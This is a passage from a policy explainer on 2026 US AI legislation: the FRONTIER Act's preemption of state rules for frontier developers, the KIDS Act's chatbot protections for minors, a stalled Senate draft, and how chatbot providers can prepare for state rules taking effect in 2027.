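Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it would let smaller companies avoid "unnecessary federal red tape", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a ban on states imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The ban would not affect state laws protecting minors or state rules on deployment. The word "new" is ambiguous because the summary names SB 53 as a target, although that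 law is already in force.

The FRONTIER Act might make compliance cheaper, but its maximum penalties are far above the states'. They reach $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and verification rules, and $10 million for violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. The bill counts a developer as large only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so the example provider, which is large under SB 53 because of its revenue, might not be large under the federal bill.

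On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that would make the federal rules a minimum. Under this "floor preemption", more protective state laws would stand and the federal rules would override weaker ones. Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than the 15 days in the June draft, but two different kinds of audit would be much harder to compare. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves this version's chances there.

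The House also passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. It would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, show crisis resources and suggest a break after three continuous hours. The law firm Pillsbury says the bill preserves state laws that give minors greater protection, so California's one-hour limit would remain. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that key senators saw little chance for the bill in its current form.

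Senators have discussed a draft of a stronger law that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws, but its text was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether these included companion-chatbot laws. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled.

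### What a provider can build now

New York's S9051B and California's age rule take effect on 1 January 2027, so providers can't wait for Congress. Age checks, AI notices, crisis protocols and children's settings are the safest investments, because the House bills would leave most state rules on them in place and the EU's duties don't depend on Congress. The main uncertainty is whether a company that both trains a model and runs the chatbot is covered by chatbot rules in the same way, since it might argue that a rule on its chatbot is a rule on a developer. Courts would have to decide.

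The duties on frontier developers are more likely to change. A developer should still prepare for the New York and Illinois incident rules that take effect in January, but it has less reason to sign a long contract now for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028. It can keep one set of test results and incident records detailed enough for any of the proposed federal reports.

Engineers should store each state's limits and age thresholds as settings they can change without rewriting the software. For example, the KIDS Act would extend the parental consent rules to 13-year-olds, but California's device signal puts users aged 13 to 15 in one bracket. A provider would have to ask those users for their exact age or seek a parent's consent for all of them.
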